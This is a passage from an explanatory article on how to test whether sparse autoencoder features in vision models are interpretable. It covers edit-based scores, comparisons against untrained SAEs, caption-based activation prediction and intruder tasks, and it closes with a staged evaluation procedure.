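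They first matched each label to the feature whose active images agreed best with the labelled ones, measured by the F1 score. Because an SAE can split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies, they also allowed up to three features per label and counted the group as active if any of them was. Groups matched the labels better than single features did.

A feature can match a label only because two things tend to occur together. In one SAE, the feature matched to "sports ball" had four top images that all showed tennis, but one had no visible ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor, Flux2, to make pairs of images that differ in one respect. They changed one attribute of a bird or removed one kind of object from a scene. Their score is

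(average change in features matched to what was added) − (average change in features matched to what was removed)

where switching on counts as 1, switching off as −1 and no change as 0. Suppose they change a solid breast to a spotted one in 100 images. The features for "spotted" switch on in 60 images and off in 5, for an average of 0.55. The features for "solid" switch off in 50 and on in 10, for an average of −0.40. The score is 0.55 + 0.40 = 0.95, out of a maximum of 2. For the scenes, where the editor only removed objects, the maximum is 1.

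The two tests sometimes give different results. For one common type of SAE on the bird images, larger dictionaries matched the labels better up to 2,048 features, but their response to the edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. The extra features responded to patterns that accompany the labels rather than to the labelled attributes themselves.

The main drawback is that people have to check the edits. An automatic classifier passed 2,504 of the edited scenes, but people rejected 36% of these, usually because part of the object remained. Klotz and colleagues reviewed nearly 4,000 scenes to obtain 2,534 good pairs. For the birds they relied more on the classifier, and they estimate that about 10% of the pairs it passed are still faulty. Features matched to attributes the editor was supposed to leave alone also changed state 21% of the time for birds and 12% for scenes. They consider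 this low, but it means a single response is weak evidence.

Labels also limit the test. A feature for something nobody labelled has no match, and vague or wrong labels make good features look bad. Three of the four top images for "orange upperparts" showed birds with orange underneath, so the feature probably represents orange plumage in general. A researcher could avoid the labels by editing the part of an image that a generated description names. For example, removing the bird from a picture of a bird on a branch would show whether "perched bird" is right.

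### Would an untrained SAE score just as well?

A metric that gives good scores to an SAE with random weights is poor evidence that training found anything meaningful. Klotz and colleagues therefore compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. They checked their own two scores and three existing metrics:

- The MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's images are, hardly changed on either dataset.
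- The Feature Monosemanticity Score, which measures how well features predict labelled attributes, failed to separate the conditions on birds but did so on scenes.
- CKNNA, which measures whether the SAE preserves each image's nearest neighbours, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

Untrained SAEs had clearly lower matching scores than trained ones, and their editing scores were almost zero. An untrained SAE's matching score still rises with dictionary size, because more features produce more chance matches. This untrained score is therefore subtracted when comparing SAEs of different sizes.

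They did not check any CLIP-based description score, so it is unknown whether one would pass, and there are reasons to doubt it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) restricted either the directions or the activation patterns of SAE features to random values. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Even a random direction in a vision model's activation space has top-activating images, and these may have enough in common for an explainer to write a fitting description.

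Such a result would mean that a high average score is weak evidence that the SAE is better than a random one. The description might still be accurate, and CLIP might have judged it correctly. The check only requires running an untrained SAE through the same explainer and judge, so anyone who uses CLIP scores to support a claim about an SAE should include it.

### Predicting activity across the image

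In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues adapted a test from language models. They divided each image into a 4 by 4 grid and had LLaVA 1.5 write a caption for each square. A Gemma language model received the captions and activations for five top images and described what the feature responds to. It then used this description to predict the activation of every square in five other top images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

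Inactive squares within the top images make useful negatives. If a branch feature is described as "bird", the prediction will be wrong for squares that show only a bird or only branches. Random images are easier negatives, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation on a mixture of top and random inputs often fails to detect descriptions that are too broad.

The method depends heavily on the captions. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled them in one test, the average score fell from 0.35 to about −0.01, so the scores reflect the content of the images. But a caption that leaves out the relevant detail makes a good feature look uninterpretable. The same Gemma model also wrote the descriptions and made the predictions.

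The evidence from people is encouraging but limited. Sixteen participants did a simplified version of the task for two features, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 images, the model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

Chiaburu and colleagues then compared this score with six standard metrics on 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and dataset. It did not correlate strongly with any of them, including the MonoSemanticity score. On DINO's final layer, the model's original activations had a slightly higher MonoSemanticity score than the SAE features (0.060 against 0.050) but a lower prediction score (0.28 against 0.35). These results are a reason not to rely on one automatic measure, but they do not test CLIP directly, because the metrics did not include a CLIP description score here either.

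### Testing the feature without a description

A team can also test whether a feature is interpretable without using a description. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) asked people and language models to find the intruder among five short texts. Four of the texts activated the feature to a similar degree, and the intruder did not activate it. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

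The two researchers did the task themselves for 56 features of a small language model and were right 65% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on each feature correlated with theirs at 0.84. They also tried a much cheaper method, using a small embedding model to check whether texts that activate a feature are closer to each other than to other texts. Its results correlated with the human results at only 0.48. They suspect that the embedding model encodes the whole passage and gives too little weight to the words on which the feature is active. A CLIP score computed on whole images could have the same problem.

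The task should work with images if the researcher marks the active regions, but this version needs its own validation. A feature could also pass while responding to unrelated things. For example, the set for a feature that responds to both cat faces and car fronts might contain two cats, two cars and a beach, and most people would correctly pick the beach as the intruder. Using several sets of images per feature, and intruders that resemble the active images, would make it harder for such features to pass.

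The results of an intruder test help explain a low score. If people can reliably find the intruder but the description predicts activity poorly, the explainer probably wrote a poor description. If they can't find it, a better description may not exist.

### A procedure for a research team

No single test covers every error, and the most informative ones are too slow to run on every feature. A team can run them in stages, using images that the explainer has not received:

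1. **CLIP score with a control, for every feature.** Compare each description with about a hundred descriptions of other features on the same images. Flag those that do not rank near the top. Treat flagged colours and textures as undecided, since the judge may be at fault.
2. **A test with negatives, for a sample of a few thousand.** Have a multimodal model other than the explainer decide which images fit the description. Include strong, weak and inactive examples as well as near misses, and correlate the answers with the activations. Add overlap for objects and parts, and generated or edited pictures where the dataset has too few suitable examples.
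3. **Human ratings, for a few hundred.** Draw the descriptions from every combination of earlier results, including those that failed.

If the team wants to claim that its SAE is interpretable, it should also put an untrained SAE through the first two stages and run the intruder task on a sample of features from both SAEs.

Failed descriptions are worth checking too, because the filter can reject accurate ones. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 descriptions pass the CLIP stage, and people accept 80% of a random sample of those and 30% of a random sample of the 2,000 that failed. The estimated accuracy of the full set is then 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%, and the filter has rejected about 600 accurate descriptions.
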